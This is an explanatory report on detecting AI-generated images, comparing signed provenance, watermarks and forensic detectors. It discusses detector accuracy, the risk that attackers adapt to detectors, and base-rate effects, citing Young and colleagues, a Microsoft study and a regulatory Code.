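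Young and colleagues consider ordinary offline cameras and computers too insecure for high-confidence results, because their owners can often tamper with the software that creates the record. They recommend protected hardware for signing.

### Forensic detectors as a last resort

Because people can remove or misuse every type of mark, Young and colleagues recommend forensic detectors as a last resort for images that the other methods miss, and as the main defence against malicious use of open-source or custom-built generators.

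Microsoft's study estimates, based on analyses by a Microsoft team, that a company's own detector could reach around 95% accuracy or more on images from known generators, provided nobody has altered the images to fool it. It calls this estimate speculative. For off-the-shelf detectors, it cites a result below 70% on leading generators and difficult test images.

The 95% figure does not directly apply to the cases for which the study most recommends detectors. The detector's developer may not know about a custom-built generator, and a malicious user has a reason to alter the image. Unfamiliarity is less of a problem with open-source generators, because the developer can download them and produce training images. But users can modify these generators, and the developer may never see the modified versions.

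Young and colleagues expect the contest between generators and detectors to continue. They cite research in which sophisticated attacks often reduced the share of fakes that detectors caught to below 70%, and in some cases below 30%. In their own experiments, training a detector on images from such attacks reduced the attackers' success rate from 41% to 2%. The attackers in that test could see the detector's output but not its internal workings, and the result does not show how well such training would work against a new type of attack.

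They also recommend giving detectors only to trusted partners, limiting the number of requests and hiding the scores. An attacker can use the score to tell whether a small change to an image helped. If the score falls from 0.97 to 0.93, the attacker can continue in the same direction, whereas a "fake" label would stay the same. But hiding the score also prevents honest users from choosing a threshold that suits their work.

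Better detectors can also do more damage through their remaining errors because people trust them more, which the study calls a paradox. In an invented example, a poor detector misses 300 of 1,000 fakes, but users accept only 10% of its "real" verdicts without further checks, so 30 fakes deceive them. A better detector misses only 50 fakes, but users accept 90% of its "real" verdicts, so 45 fakes deceive them. The improvement does harm here because trust rises faster than errors fall. If users accepted half of the better detector's "real" verdicts, only 25 fakes would deceive them.

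The paradox is therefore a reason to present results carefully, and does not show that better detectors are undesirable.

### The argument from unmarked images

One argument for forensic detectors is that the people with the most reason to deceive can choose a generator that adds no marks. With an open-weight generator, whose trained weights anyone can download, the user controls the software and can switch off the watermark. Signing is also difficult on a user's own computer because the signing key has to stay secret, a problem the Code acknowledges. For generators under open-source licences, it is also enough under the Code for the documentation to advise users against removing metadata.

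Even honest use leaves many generated images unmarked. Marks can disappear when people share or edit a picture, and images that already exist don't gain them when a rule takes effect. People can also paste generated pixels into a photograph with a program that doesn't record the edit. A forensic detector needs no cooperation from the generator's maker, the user or the website, and it can examine an image years after it was made.

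Forensic analysis could also expose a misplaced watermark. If an attacker copies a watermark onto an authentic photograph, the watermark detector may indicate AI use even though the pixels contain a camera's usual traces. The forensic result would not be conclusive, but it would give an investigator a reason to ask for the original file.

These arguments establish a need that marks cannot meet. They do not show that current detectors can meet it, and wider use of marks could even make a detector's alarms less trustworthy. Suppose that a collection contains 200 AI-generated images and 800 photographs, and that a forensic detector catches 80% of AI images and wrongly flags 5% of photographs. A mark detector then identifies 150 of the AI images, leaving the forensic detector with the rest:

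| Images given to the forensic detector | AI images flagged | Photographs flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole collection: 200 AI images, 800 photographs | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| Images without a detectable mark: 50 AI images, 800 photographs | 40 | 40 | 50% |
| Suspicious unmarked images: 50 AI images, 50 photographs | 40 | 2 or 3 | about 94% |

The detector's error rates are the same in every row. In the second row, checking for marks has removed most of the AI images but none of the photographs, so half of the remaining alarms are false. In practice, the detection rate might also fall, because more of the unmarked AI images would come from modified or unfamiliar generators.

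The last row supports the Code's decision to let providers limit forensic results to experts. A fact-checker who already has other reasons to doubt an image starts with a higher probability that it is fake, and can look for further evidence after a detector flags it. The 94% figure is optimistic, however, because a detector may also be more likely to misclassify photographs that look suspicious to a person.

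A forensic detector offers weak protection to a photographer accused of fabrication. Even if its verdict is "real", an opponent can point out that detectors miss fakes. Young and colleagues argue that only a digital signature on the original file gives trustworthy protection against such an accusation. They also warn that an attacker can generate a close imitation of a real photograph, get a detector to correctly flag the imitation as fake, and use that result to discredit the original.

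But signatures cannot help verify unsigned photographs, and people who document abuses may not have a camera that can sign securely. The study warns against dismissing their pictures because they lack a provenance record. Forensic analysis remains useful in such cases as one part of an investigation.
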